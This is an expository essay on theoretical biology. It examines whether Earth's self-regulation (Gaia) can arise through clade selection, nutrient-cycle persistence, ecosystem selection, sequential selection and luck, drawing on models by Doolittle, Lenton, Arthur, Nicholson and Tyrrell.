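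He compares the Earth to a chemostat, a laboratory vessel that keeps a culture of growing cells at a constant density. Each cell is competing to be the ancestor of all the cells at some future time. Its line may win because its cells divide faster, or because of a trait that only the line as a whole has, such as variety.

Suppose a chemostat at 30 °C holds a billion cells, half from a uniform line and half from a variable one. In each generation, a tenth of the variable line's cells are suited to 40 °C instead and fail to divide, so the ratio of variable to uniform cells falls by 10 per cent per generation. After 50 generations, the variable line is down to about 5 million cells, and after 200 it has probably gone. But if the temperature jumps to 40 °C at generation 50 and kills every cell not suited to it, about half a million variable cells survive, and all later cells descend from them.

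Boyle raises the concern that a clade's survival may be only a by-product of selection among its organisms. The variable line passes the test that separates selection from sorting. Selection among cells works against variability, so it cannot explain why the variable line outlasts the other. A line that outlasted the other by dividing faster would fail the test. The timing also matters, since a jump in temperature after 200 generations would come too late.

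In *Making the Most of Clade Selection*, Doolittle argues that a clade can build complex adaptations without reproducing, because speciation within it takes the place of reproduction. This partly answers Papale's worry that things that persist without reproducing accumulate improvements too slowly.

The main difficulty is that LUCA's rivals died out too soon. Hermida and Okasha point out that most of the traits the Gaia hypothesis is meant to explain appeared much later. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, for instance, dates from about 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years after LUCA. Competition between LUCA and its rivals had ended by then, so it could not have favoured one way of regulating oxygen over another.

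Selection among clades within LUCA's clade may still be occurring, but Hermida and Okasha reply that this is not selection among whole biospheres. They also doubt that the chemostat is a good model of clade selection, because they see little reason to expect one branch of life to become the ancestor of all future life, as one line of cells does in a chemostat. If that did happen, the biosphere would lose much of its ecological diversity and become less resilient. Clade selection could therefore help explain why all organisms share a genetic code, but it is a poor explanation of how the climate or the air came to be regulated.

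### The song and the singers

Nutrient cycles avoid the problem of timing because new ones have kept forming and displacing old ones. Doolittle's theory about them goes by the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". A folk song can last for centuries, even though its singers die, because people who hear it learn it.

In the nitrogen cycle, unrelated species can carry out the same step, such as turning ammonium into nitrate, and microbes sometimes acquire the genes for it from one another. If one species that uses nitrate dies out, the nitrate remains, and another species can live on it. Doolittle says the cycle "recruits" organisms, meaning that each step creates a niche for organisms that can perform the next one. He calls the continual renewal of the pattern "re-production", with a hyphen, because no earlier cycle is its parent.

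The theory relies on the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator passes on its structure in copies, as a gene does. An interactor acts as a whole in dealing with its environment, and how well it does so affects which replicators leave more copies. An organism is the usual example. In Hull's scheme only the replicators have to make copies of themselves, so a nutrient cycle can be an interactor without having offspring.

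Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski, in *Community-level evolutionary processes*, describe how this could work for communities that regularly break up. Suppose three species of microbe grow better together than apart. Groups of three cells form at random from a large pool in which each species makes up 10 per cent, so about 6 groups in 1,000 contain all three. These groups grow more than the rest, and when all the groups dissolve, they return more cells to the pool. Once each species makes up 12 per cent of the pool, about 10 groups in 1,000 contain all three. The combination has become more common, although no group descends from any other.

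This makes selection for patterns of interaction easier to accept, but it also weakens the conclusions that such selection can support. Lean and colleagues acknowledge that one species can cultivate a community that benefits only some of the other species, or none of them. An interaction may therefore spread without benefiting the community as a whole.

Doolittle's theory also has a simpler rival, which Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) call "byproducts plus feedback" in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*. On this view, nutrients circulate because organisms release waste that other organisms can use, and we need not assume that cycles themselves undergo selection. To improve on this explanation, the theory must show that a cycle's persistence changes which genes become common.

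### When two cycles compete

Selection among cycles requires more than one cycle, and cycles are hard to count. If organisms can recycle an element by reactions A and B, or by reactions C, D and B, these could be two cycles that share a step or one cycle with a branch. Real cycles are far more entangled. Hermida and Okasha add that it is often hard to tell whether two cycles are competing variants or partners that support each other. And if all the cycles together form a single unit, as Doolittle has argued that Gaian adaptations require, that unit again belongs to no population.

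Boyle and colleagues try to solve the counting problem by looking at how each route affects the rest of the planet. They count a route, together with the genes that drive it, as a separate variant only if it has a lasting effect on the Earth's climate or chemistry that changes its own chances of persisting relative to other routes.

The main example is the Great Oxidation, when oxygen built up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. Organisms that released oxygen and organisms that breathed it formed one loop, and older organisms that lived without oxygen formed others. The oxygen made most of the planet uninhabitable for the organisms in the older loops. An earlier form of the nitrogen cycle may instead have held back the modern form, which depends on oxygen, by consuming more oxygen than it helped to produce.

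Under this definition, a nutrient cycle outcompetes others by changing the environment in ways that favor it. Boyle concedes that this keeps conditions habitable for the dominant organisms, but not necessarily for life as a whole.

### Simulating the competition

The hardest case for the theory is recycling that puts the organisms doing it at a disadvantage. Boyle summarizes the idea that cycles can survive even then, if the nutrient is essential and becomes so scarce that only populations that recycle it survive. A 2022 model applied this idea to two species, each of which feeds on a substance that the other can excrete. In both species, "producers" excrete the useful substance and "non-producers" do not. Producers grow slightly more slowly, with a growth penalty that the modellers set at 0.001 in some runs and 0.01 in others. All individuals have equal access to the substances, so producers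 get no special benefit from excreting them.

Both substances also flow in from outside. In runs of 2,000 generations, the modellers stopped this supply after 500 generations, for 100 or 150 generations at a time. Populations with too few producers used up what was left and died out, while those with enough could live on recycled material. The less production burdened the producers, the more of them were present when the supply stopped, and the longer the population could survive without it. No population could have survived indefinitely this way, because each round of recycling lost some of the material.

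The modellers then tried to make recycling permanent. They repeatedly stopped the supply for 100 generations, leaving only one randomly chosen individual alive at the start of each shut-off. Producers could now take over by luck, even though producing put them at a disadvantage. Halfway through the run, they switched off mutation so that non-producers could not reappear. The population then either settled into stable recycling or, more typically, collapsed.

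These runs show that a harsh environment can preserve recycling that selection among individuals would remove. They are weaker evidence that this would happen on a real planet, because the producers came to dominate by chance, the modellers kept them dominant by ending mutation, and the two species were complementary from the start.

The 2025 simulation by Boyle and colleagues, which does not need a cost, has four species, one for each of the reactions A, B, C and D. Each species has one genotype that performs its reaction and one that does not. The waste from A and B together slowly uses up a reservoir in the climate system. When the reservoir runs out, the climate shifts abruptly, as it might if a frozen store of greenhouse gas suddenly escaped. The new climate suppresses the species that performs C, and the route through A and B replaces the route through C, D and B.

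Whether this happens depends on how fast the climate responds. In two runs that differed only in this speed, the route through A and B took over when the climate changed 10 times more slowly than the organisms, but nothing changed when the climate was 20 times slower. Boyle and colleagues compare this to the randomness of mutation, because the speed of the climate is unrelated to why the organisms evolved their reactions.

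They also ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings they compared. Without the effect on the climate, the element circulated most when selection strongly favoured the genotypes that performed the reactions, as "byproducts plus feedback" would predict. With the effect switched on, the route through A and B generally displaced the other, even though selection favoured the working genotype equally in all four species.

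This gives Boyle and colleagues a criterion for telling selection of cycles from selection of genotypes. They held the rates of selection and mutation constant and varied only the strength of the link with the climate. The more strongly the climate suppressed C, the more completely the route through A and B dominated. Selection among genotypes within a species cannot explain this relationship, because changing the climate link did not alter which genotype did better in any species. The criterion closely resembles the test that Damuth and Heisler proposed for selection among species.

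This approach works well in a simulation, where one can vary the climate link and leave the rest alone, but nobody can do this with the Great Oxidation. The modellers also decided that the new climate would harm C and spare A and B, so the simulation shows that cycles can compete but not how often they do. Using a separate model, they estimate a probability of roughly 1 in 20 that the necessary events would occur together: an interaction between life and its environment arises, survives local natural selection, lasts until it affects the planet, and then benefits from that effect. They expect this to matter only in rare and major upheavals.

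The outcome was also bad for recycling, since the average amount of the element in the system fell when the route through C and D disappeared. Boyle and colleagues call this a form of "tragedy of the commons". The result supports Doolittle's claim that cycles can undergo selection, but gives no reason to expect the selected cycles to make the planet more habitable.

### Communities in linked flasks

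Ecosystems are better candidates in one respect, because they occupy different places and can spread from one to another. Arthur and Wilkinson think that Doolittle's chemostat argument would be more convincing as a simulation, and point out that a very similar one already exists. This is the Flask model, which Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton introduced in 2007. Lenton describes how it works:

1. A flask of well-mixed liquid receives a steady supply of nutrients and loses some of its contents at a steady rate.
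2. Each microbe's genes determine which nutrients it takes in and which it excretes. They also determine how it changes other conditions, such as temperature or acidity, and which conditions it prefers. No microbe can eat its own waste.
3. Microbes that feed well divide, and their offspring sometimes mutate. Changes to the surroundings are free by-products of growth.
4. As the original nutrients run short, mutants that can live on the waste of others spread. Their waste feeds others in turn until the loops close, and the population grows to the limit set by the supply of energy.

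Natural selection among individuals is enough to produce this recycling, since each microbe only eats what is available. The recycling can break down if the microbes change the temperature faster than they can adapt to it. Occasionally "rebel" microbes that have found an unused resource change the temperature so quickly that everything dies. More often the population crashes and recovers, and different microbes with the same feeding genes rebuild much the same cycle, which makes this the best example of a cycle outlasting the organisms that carry it out.

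To get regulation as well as recycling, the modellers linked several flasks and let some liquid pass between them. In one version, all microbes prefer the same temperature. As in ExoGaia, a microbe gains no advantage over its neighbours by warming the liquid they share. But if a flask is too cold and its microbes happen to warm it, they all grow better and come to outnumber those in a flask whose microbes cool it.

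Suppose the improved flask holds 10,000 microbes and its neighbour 1,000, and each sends 1 per cent of its microbes to the other. The improved flask sends 100 and receives 10, so newcomers make up 9 per cent of the neighbour's population but only 0.1 per cent of the improved flask's. The community that improves its surroundings therefore spreads into the other flask and begins to warm it too.

This process operates only when temperature limits growth. If nutrients limit it instead, a better temperature does not make a flask more crowded, so its community has no advantage. The temperature can then drift until it limits growth again and selection among communities resumes. When the modellers suddenly changed conditions from outside, the average effect of the microbes tended to oppose the change. Regulation also worked when the microbes' preferences could evolve, a condition that caused difficulty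 in some versions of Daisyworld.

Regulation was best and extinctions were fewest at intermediate rates of mixing. Without mixing, a good community could not spread, but with too much, the flasks would behave like one large flask, leaving no separate communities to select between. Adding more flasks also made extinction less likely. In a further version, closing the recycling loop reduced the fitness of the microbes that did it, but communities that recycled were denser and so could still out-spread communities full of cheats.

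*Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* therefore limits the claim to recycling at local scales and to conditions that vary from place to place. The model could apply to soil moisture or the temperature of a patch of sea. Selection among ecosystems could not regulate a well-mixed gas such as carbon dioxide.

### Selecting ecosystems in the laboratory

In 2000, William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and R. Elias tried selecting whole ecosystems. According to Lean and colleagues, the experimenters in one case grew seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, in pots of soil. Each line had 15 pots. The experimenters chose the three with the greatest plant mass, or the least in lines selected for low mass. They mixed the soil from these three into a slurry and used it to start the next 15 pots. Each generation of pots therefore inherited a sample of soil microbes from the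 last.

The biologist Charles Goodnight wrote in a commentary that Swenson and colleagues had shown that selection at the level of the ecosystem can cause evolutionary change. Lean and colleagues accept that this experiment and others like it produced evolution by selection, but object that the experimenters supplied the inheritance themselves. If enough soil is moved from an old pot to a new one, the new pot will almost certainly resemble the old. In nature, a community may depend on which species arrives first, and organisms constantly move in from elsewhere. The experiments therefore show that selection can change ecosystems that have parents, but they do not show that wild ecosystems have parents.

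Evidence from outdoor experiments is even less direct. Some researchers plant trees of several genotypes in one garden and compare the insect communities that gather on them. If the tree's genotype accounts for 40 per cent of the variation among those communities, they report a "community heritability" of 0.4. But the insects may have flown in from anywhere, and Lean and colleagues warn that the figure can be high even if no community ever descended from another. Conversely, a community could copy itself perfectly and still have a heritability of zero if the relevant genes did not vary.

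A tree would come closer to reproducing its community if its seeds landed in a new place and attracted the same kinds of insects. But Lean and colleagues think that even then the community may be better described as an effect of the tree's genes than as a unit of selection.

### How many parents are too many

These results bear on the objection that ecosystems have too many parents for selection to act on them. Lenton replies that critics assert this of particular cases when they should measure how much continuity there is. In the Flask model, communities never pass intact from one flask to another, but enough of their composition carries over for selection among them to work.

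To tell whether selection can act on ponds, one would have to measure how many older ponds contribute to each new one. Suppose each new pond draws equally on *n* older ponds, chosen at random, and its character is the average of theirs. The variance among the new ponds is then 1/*n* of the variance among the old ones, so half remains with two sources and a twentieth with 20. Repeated mixing soon makes the ponds so alike that selection has almost nothing to act on, unless mutation and chance arrivals keep creating new differences.

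How many parents are too many therefore depends on how quickly mixing removes the differences between ecosystems, compared with how quickly new differences arise and affect which ecosystems spread. This is also why the Flask model worked best with moderate mixing. Lenton is right that the question has to be settled by measurement, but a model whose programmers choose the rate of mixing cannot provide that measurement for a real forest or lake.

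Doolittle avoids the problem differently, by following separate traits instead of whole communities. A pond may have 20 sources and still get all its nitrogen-fixing genes from one of them. Those genes can then become more common because of what they do for the pond, even if the pond as a whole resembles none of its sources. This allows for selection on particular interactions, but it gives up the idea that selection has shaped the whole ecosystem. Lean and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether wild communities can evolve as units in Lewontin's sense. To answer it, ecologists would have to test whether new communities resemble the ones that supplied their members more than they resemble others in similar conditions.

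## How a single system can become more stable over time

There are many clades, nutrient cycles and ecosystems, so one can last longer or spread further than another. The Earth as a whole is a single system, but it passes through different states, and some last longer than others. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that became stable by passing through different states until it reached one that lasted.

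### The homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how a brain that works mechanically could learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes his machine, the homeostat, which had four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sent the others a current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and the currents it received pushed its own magnet back or further out. Depending on the connections, the four magnets either settled at the centre or swung away faster and faster.

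Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, and Ashby took the electrical values for these positions from a table of random numbers. Together, the four switches had 390,625 possible settings. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved to the next position. If the new setting was also unstable, the switch kept moving until the magnet returned.

In one test Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit, and the first new position happened to make the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection a second time, three positions failed and the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, changed its settings and became stable again. When he removed the fibre, it lost its stability because the new setting worked only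 with the fibre in place.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's autopilot. If an engineer connects an autopilot to the wing flaps backwards, it will make every roll worse until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the tilt was large enough to trigger its switches, which would replace the failing response with another. A thermostat can't do this because its response is fixed.

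Ashby compared this to natural selection. Stable arrangements replace unstable ones, which destroy themselves, much as successful organisms replace those that die before they can breed. The homeostat does this without a population, and nobody has to know in advance which settings will work. But it does need a designer, because Ashby chose the range in which the magnets should stay and installed the switches that turned when they left it.

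### Sequential selection

On a planet, a collapse of the living world could have the same effect as the switches. In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton and colleagues call this process sequential selection. The idea came partly from letters by the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who imagined that a complex system might learn "through repetitions over time alone". He thought natural selection, which works through repetitions in both time and space, was much more powerful.

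The process begins when organisms evolve a new ability that changes their environment. If the change helps them grow, they spread and change the environment further, until they push it past the conditions that suit them best. Further growth then worsens conditions, and this negative feedback can keep the planet's conditions stable, as it does on a Daisyworld with only black daisies.

If the harm arrives late, however, organisms may make the planet nearly uninhabitable before their own growth slows. The planet might freeze over almost completely, with life surviving only in a few warm places, such as hot springs. The survivors later spread and change the environment again. An arrangement that happens to be stable lasts until a new ability or an outside shock upsets it.

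Life may not reach a stable arrangement before a collapse kills everything. In one model that Lenton and colleagues describe, the number of possible stable states rose exponentially with the number of environmental variables, but the chance of being in a stable state that was also habitable fell roughly linearly. A homeostat with more units also took longer to settle. Lenton and colleagues call the process "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning that it stops at the first arrangement that works and cannot refine it.

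### Why memory makes a difference

Suppose first that each collapse erases everything. Arthur and Nicholson represent this case with a ten-sided die. A player rolls it, leaves it for as many turns as the number it shows, and then rolls again. The average roll is 5.5, but after the first few rolls, the number showing on a random turn averages 7, because high numbers stay longer. For a die with M faces, the number showing averages (2M + 1)/3.

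If each reset is total, the system's hundredth state is no more likely to last than its first. An observer is still likely to find the system in one of its longer-lasting states, because it spends more time in them.

In another game the die has a memory. It starts with a single face, and each time it shows its highest number, the player adds a face with the next number up. Later rolls are now better on average, though progress slows down. A die with 10 faces takes 10 rolls on average to show its highest number, and each roll lasts an average of 5.5 turns, so the next face takes about 55 turns to earn. With 100 faces it takes about 5,050. The expected number on turn *t* is approximately

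(2 × ∛(6*t*) + 1) / 3

which is about 12 after 1,000 turns and 121 after a million.

The rules help here because every new face is better than all the old ones. If the player instead added faces with random numbers from 1 to 10 to an ordinary ten-sided die, the die would have just as much memory, but its rolls would still average 5.5. In a third game, the player earns extra dice instead of extra faces, rolls them all and counts only the highest. Two ten-sided dice then give an average of 7.15. Having more possibilities helps in this game, provided that something selects the best one.

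### The entropic ratchet

*Selection Principles for Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2022) explains the upward trend with the analogy of a particle bouncing around in a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The particle soon hits the opening of a small box, but it takes much longer to leave a large one. It therefore usually ends up in the larger boxes, even though no force pushes it towards them.

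Suppose the boxes hold 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 litres. After a long time the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the 1,111 litres, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being in the largest box. In physics terms, the box the particle is in is its macro-state, and its exact position is its micro-state. The entropy of a macro-state is the logarithm of the number of micro-states it contains. The particle therefore drifts towards higher entropy, which is why Lenton calls the process an entropic ratchet, although the particle can still return to a smaller box.

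For Gaia, a macro-state is described by properties such as the total mass of living matter and the average temperature, and a micro-state is a particular combination of organisms and surroundings. A large, diverse biosphere can exist in many more combinations than a small, simple one. Lenton adds that life can increase the number of possible combinations, for example by evolving better photosynthesis or recycling, and can also reduce it, as when it sets off a global freeze. The same kind of slow, stepwise change occurs when a magnetic field penetrates certain superconductors, so the mechanism is not specific to life.

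The order of the boxes matters. If they stood in a random order, the particle would still usually be in a large box, but it would not tend to move in one direction. Arthur and Nicholson use the random order to represent sequential selection without memory. The ratchet thus assumes that a system leaving one state usually lands near a slightly larger one. Arthur and Nicholson used a model of evolving species to find out whether living things could produce that pattern themselves.

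### Growing stability in the Tangled Nature model

Each species in the Tangled Nature model is a string of 20 binary digits, which allows for about a million species. Arthur and Nicholson's version repeats these steps:

1. Pick an individual at random and work out its chance of reproducing from its fitness.
2. If it reproduces, copy its digits, with a 1 per cent chance of changing each one. About 18 per cent of offspring therefore belong to a new species.
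3. Pick an individual at random and kill it with a probability of 20 per cent.

The fitness of species *i* is

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*n*ⱼ − Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*N*ⱼ − *μN* − *νN*²

Here *N* is the total population, *N*ⱼ is the number of individuals of species *j*, and *n*ⱼ is that species' share of the total. *J*ᵢⱼ measures how much species *j* directly helps or harms species *i*, and *K*ᵢⱼ measures how much it helps or harms species *i* by changing the environment. The modellers drew both at random, with help and harm equally likely. They set three quarters of the direct effects to zero and made the environmental effects much weaker. The last two terms represent crowding. A species grows when its fitness is above about −1.4, the level at which its chance of reproducing equals the 20 per cent chance of death.

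A few abundant species that benefit one another soon form a "core", and many rare species form a "cloud" around it. Occasionally a mutant gains so much from the core species that it multiplies rapidly. It crowds them out, then declines because it depended on them, a collapse that Arthur and Nicholson call a quake. A new core forms from the remaining species, including some from the cloud. Whichever combination grows fastest fills the available space, which favours species that help one another and do not spoil their surroundings. This selection by growth has the same effect as counting only the highest die in the dice game.

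Crowding makes a populous core harder to disrupt. With the values that Arthur and Nicholson chose for μ and ν, a mutant can spread in a population of 500 only if its direct and environmental benefits from the other species add up to about 50. In a population of 1,000, they must add up to about 104. A larger population also produces more mutants, any of which might start a quake, so greater stability was not guaranteed. But a larger population also maintains a larger cloud, which gives the next core more species to draw on.

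Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times, starting each run with 500 individuals of one species. On average, the population, the number of species and the size of the core all rose with the logarithm of time, so each grew about as much between generations 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. Quakes became rarer, and most runs lasted to the end.

A separate experiment had no mutation, and the system was restarted with a fresh set of species whenever everything died. Most runs still ended in a populous, long-lived state, but only because they were restarted until they reached one. The starting population was always 500 individuals, but runs that began with more species ended with larger populations and needed fewer restarts. This supports the idea that a stock of diversity matters.

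The model gives weaker support to the idea that life improves its environment. The species that lasted did benefit the environment on balance, but this benefit showed no clear increase over time. Arthur and Nicholson explain that the direct effects between species can be much stronger, and that just after a quake there are too few organisms to affect their surroundings much. Most of the growing stability therefore seems to come from species helping one another. Rarer quakes mean that a community lasts longer, which is different from homeostasis, where a system opposes changes in some quantity.

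Lenton describes later versions that come closer to Gaia. When the modellers slowly made conditions worse from outside, the simulated life tended to counteract the change. Sudden shocks destroyed some of the biospheres but generally led to more populous and stable ones.

Arthur and Nicholson argue that the model is not contrived, because a very general equation for interacting populations takes almost the same form when approximated near an equilibrium. However, the equilibrium they use is an empty world, and quakes happen when the world is crowded. The approximation also gives no reason to think that the effects of real species on one another resemble random numbers.

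The claim that the Earth has the necessary memory is better supported. Many microbes can lie dormant through bad conditions, and researchers have reported reviving some after thousands or even millions of years. Trees and animals survived the ice ages in small refuges and later spread again. Microbes also pass genes to unrelated species, so a useful gene can outlast the species in which it arose.

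### Cumulative selection

Arthur later gave a general account of how a single system can improve, using the philosopher Karen Neander's term "cumulative selection" for a random search that keeps earlier gains and builds on them. He proposes three conditions:

1. The system's features vary randomly over time.
2. Some of its states last longer than others.
3. The variation stays below an "error threshold", above which the system loses its gains too quickly to build on them.

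None of these requires a population or offspring. Arthur's simplest example is Pando, a quaking aspen grove of about 40 hectares. Its trunks last longer on good soil, and a new trunk can come up only 30 to 40 metres from an old one, so the grove grows denser there. If new trunks could come up anywhere, they would reach the good soil only by luck, and when the old ones died there would be no younger trunks nearby to replace them. Van Valen's beach does not qualify, because weathering only sorts the grains that are already there.

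To show how much difference it makes to keep earlier gains, Arthur adapts an example from Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A lock has 23 wheels, each with the 26 letters of the alphabet, and it opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* without its spaces. Someone spins the wheels once a second:

| Method | Expected number of tries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All the letters must be right at once | 26²³ | About 10²⁵ years |
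| Correct letters stay, but only in order from left to right | 576 | About 10 minutes |
| Correct letters stay, in any order | 97 | About a minute and a half |

For a phrase of *L* letters from an alphabet of *b*, blind guessing takes *b*ᴸ tries on average. If *p* is the chance of getting a given letter right, here 1/26, keeping each correct letter takes *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) tries when the letters must be found in order, and about (ln *L* + 0.577)/*p* when they can be found in any order. Doubling the length of the phrase squares the number of tries for blind guessing, doubles it for letters found in order, and adds only 18 tries for letters found in any order. Having many locks hardly helps with blind guessing. A billion tries on one lock can be expected to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion tries on each of a billion locks a phrase of about 12. Ashby had noticed the advantage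 of keeping partial successes, since the index to his journal at ashby.info includes a note that selection in stages can cut the time from 2ᴾ to P.

The error threshold matters when correct letters can be spun again. In the any-order case, Arthur's formula gives a threshold of 1/(25 × 22), or about 0.18 per cent per second for each correct letter. At that rate, each wheel is right about 96 per cent of the time, and all 23 are right together about a third of the time. If the rate were 5 per cent per second, it would take roughly four years for all 23 to be right together.

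### What the lock takes for granted

The lock, unlike evolution, has a target. Arthur replies that he is working backwards from something that already exists, such as an eye, and asking whether small random changes could have produced it in a reasonable time. His answer is fair, because the calculation does not require anything to aim at the phrase.

A biosphere can build up a stabilizing arrangement one part at a time only if the early parts last until the rest are in place. In a population of organisms, reproduction preserves useful traits, because the organisms that have them leave more descendants. In a biosphere, each part would have to make the present state last longer or survive for some other reason. A nutrient cycle with four steps, for example, may recycle nothing until it has all four. The first three could still last if they benefited the organisms that performed them, but then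 ordinary natural selection would be preserving them.

Arthur acknowledges part of this difficulty with a word puzzle. To turn HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, using only real words, one can go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. For other pairs, the path may be extremely long or not exist. The 10-minute figure applies only if there is a path and every step along it holds.

This also casts doubt on Arthur's claim that his three conditions are sufficient. He argues that the lock model assumes nothing else and performs cumulative selection, but one successful model shows only that such systems can accumulate gains, not that they always do. Imagine a lock whose wheels turn slowly, one at a time, and catch only when all 23 letters are right. Its features vary randomly and one of its states lasts longer than the rest, yet opening it would take at least about as many tries as blind guessing.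 Arthur could answer that this lock fails the third condition, since he defines the error threshold as the point beyond which no accumulation occurs. But then the conditions are sufficient by definition, and nobody can check whether a planet meets them without first finding out whether its gains accumulate. It would be clearer to add a condition that partial gains must tend to last.

Arthur also argues that natural selection is a special case of cumulative selection, in which the system is a whole population. If small beaks are an advantage, he says, a population in which 90 per cent of the birds have them keeps its make-up for longer than one in which 50 per cent do. His formula for the change in each generation is *ax*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of small beaks and *a* is their advantage. With an advantage of 0.1, the share rises by 0.9 percentage points at 90 per cent and by 2.5 points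 at 50 per cent, but also by only 0.9 points at 10 per cent. How slowly a population changes therefore doesn't show the direction of selection, which still has to be explained by the difference in the birds' survival and reproduction.

### One history and one case

Hermida and Okasha accept that a system like this may become more resilient, but they doubt that this should be called selection, because a new stable state does not outcompete other states that exist alongside it. They rely on Lewontin's distinction between variational and transformational explanations, which Sober's music class illustrates. The explanation is variational if an exam picks the children, and transformational if training improves each child. Darwin's theory is variational, while Lamarck's idea that animals adapt during their lives by using or not using their organs is transformational.

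Sequential selection explains only how one biosphere came to have its present features. The small number of biospheres is not in itself the difficulty, because even when only one dodo was left, past selection could still explain why the population consisted of a flightless bird rather than a different bird that could fly.

This objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for the mechanism. Arthur does not claim that Gaia evolves by natural selection, and he says that biologists may reasonably keep the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce. He uses "select" only in its everyday sense, in which a person can select a camera setting without having a population of cameras. Lenton agrees that a single Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection at its own level.

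Hermida and Okasha also object that nobody can tell selection from chance with only one case. They compare a biosphere that has a protective trait and survives to a biased coin that lands heads on its only toss. A coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads will give about 60 heads in 100 tosses, about 10 more than a fair coin would, but nobody can say whether a particular head is one of the extra 10. They allow that a strong enough effect might outweigh chance even in a single biosphere, but they call the hypothesis "empirically inscrutable" because nobody could detect this.

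The objection works well against claims about a particular trait. It works less well against the claim that memory makes a system more stable, because a single planet can pass through many stable periods, and researchers can compare later periods with earlier ones. If the periods' lengths were unrelated to their order, four successive periods would run from shortest to longest only one time in 24. Lenton therefore proposes testing whether upheavals that begin within the biosphere have become less frequent or smaller, though such a trend would be difficult to find in the Earth's history. Even a clear trend would not show which traits had caused it.

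Arthur and Wilkinson ask only that Gaia be consistent with natural selection, and they think the argument over the word "Darwinian" is a distraction. They even cite Hermida and Okasha's complaint that Doolittle's project would stretch Darwinism too far. The two pairs disagree less about the label than it first appears, since neither thinks that a single changing biosphere is an ordinary case of natural selection.

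Arthur and Wilkinson consider the alternative, persistence combined with change, a powerful mechanism that models have already shown at work. Hermida and Okasha think it gives a plausible account of how a single system changed, but no good way to tell whether the system's stabilizing features kept it going. The models cannot settle this disagreement because their rules specify what survives a collapse and how much it helps the next community. For Earth, researchers would have to establish both from the traces of past collapses.

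## Luck, observer selection and the evidence from Earth's history

The traces of past collapses are hard to interpret, partly because nobody could study them on a planet where a collapse had killed everything. Life on Earth took 3 to 4 billion years to produce observers, so any observers will find that their planet stayed habitable throughout, however unlikely that was. Scientists call this observer selection, or the weak anthropic principle.

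Suppose that only one planet in a billion stays habitable long enough for observers to evolve, purely by luck. Our galaxy has billions of small, rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars, so a few would probably stay habitable that long, and observers would live only on those few. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, treats this combination of luck and observer selection as the main alternative to explanations based on stabilizing feedback.

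Boyle compares asking why the Earth stayed habitable with asking why one always sees roads when driving. Observer selection answers the question about the Earth, but it does not explain how the Earth differed from a planet that froze. The Earth may have had better feedbacks, or it may only have avoided a large asteroid at a bad moment. Some explanations of Gaia also rely on observer selection. Arthur and Nicholson point out that under selection by survival or sequential selection, we see regulating mechanisms partly because observers could evolve only during a long stable period.

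### Testing luck against feedback

Earth would have needed a lot of luck to stay habitable by chance alone. Geological processes replace the carbon in the air, sea, soil and living things about every 100,000 years. If these reservoirs lost carbon 25 per cent faster than they gained it, the oceans would freeze within a few million years, and if the imbalance went the other way, they would boil away within a few tens of millions of years.

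Tyrrell simulated planets whose only property was their temperature, *T*. It changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

where *f*(*T*) is the warming or cooling that the planet's feedbacks cause at that temperature, and *φt* is a slow push that grows over time, such as the brightening of a star. Each run went as follows:

1. The program chose between 2 and 20 temperatures, evenly spaced from −10 to 60 °C, and gave each a random rate of warming or cooling. It filled in the rates between them by interpolation.
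2. The planet started at a random temperature in that range and suffered random shocks. On average there were 12,000 of about 2 °C, 220 of about 8 °C, and two or three of about 32 °C.
3. The run ended when the temperature left the range or when 3 billion years had passed.

A planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 of its runs, and one designed with strong corrective feedbacks survived all 1,000. Tyrrell then ran 100,000 random planets 100 times each, keeping a planet's feedbacks the same but changing its shocks and starting temperature. About 1.45 per cent of the runs succeeded. The table compares the results with what one would expect if the same number of successes had depended only on chance or only on feedbacks:

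| | Planets that survived at least once | Planets that survived every time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | About 77,000 | 0 |
| Feedbacks alone | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Simulation | 8,710 | 1 |

A planet that survived one run of Tyrrell's model had a 39 per cent chance of surviving another, 27 times the average for all planets. Long survival is therefore strong evidence of stabilizing feedbacks, but a planet that has them can still easily fail. In all 37 variants of the model, the results fell between pure luck and guaranteed survival. But success rates differed greatly among the variants, so 39 per cent is not an estimate of the Earth's chances.

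Earth scientists had paid little attention to luck. In *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable*, Tyrrell recalls being "shot down" at a meeting for suggesting that luck played a part. Noah Planavsky of Yale University told Eos, an Earth science magazine, that researchers had not tried to think meaningfully about the role of chance.

The simulation does not test the Gaia hypothesis, because its feedbacks could come from either organisms or rocks. The feedbacks also stay fixed in the main runs, so a planet cannot become more stable with age, unlike in models of sequential selection.

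### How much luck can find

Arthur rejects the idea of a "lucky Gaia", using the letter lock described earlier. In N tries, blind guessing can be expected to match log₁₀ N / log₁₀ 26 letters. The Milky Way has about a trillion stars, and there is evidence that each has at least one planet. If every planet is one try, guessing should match 12/1.415, or about 8.5, of the phrase's 23 letters. Ten billion more galaxies of the same size would add only seven letters. Arthur concludes that a system as complex as the Earth's linked chemical cycles must have come from some mechanism.

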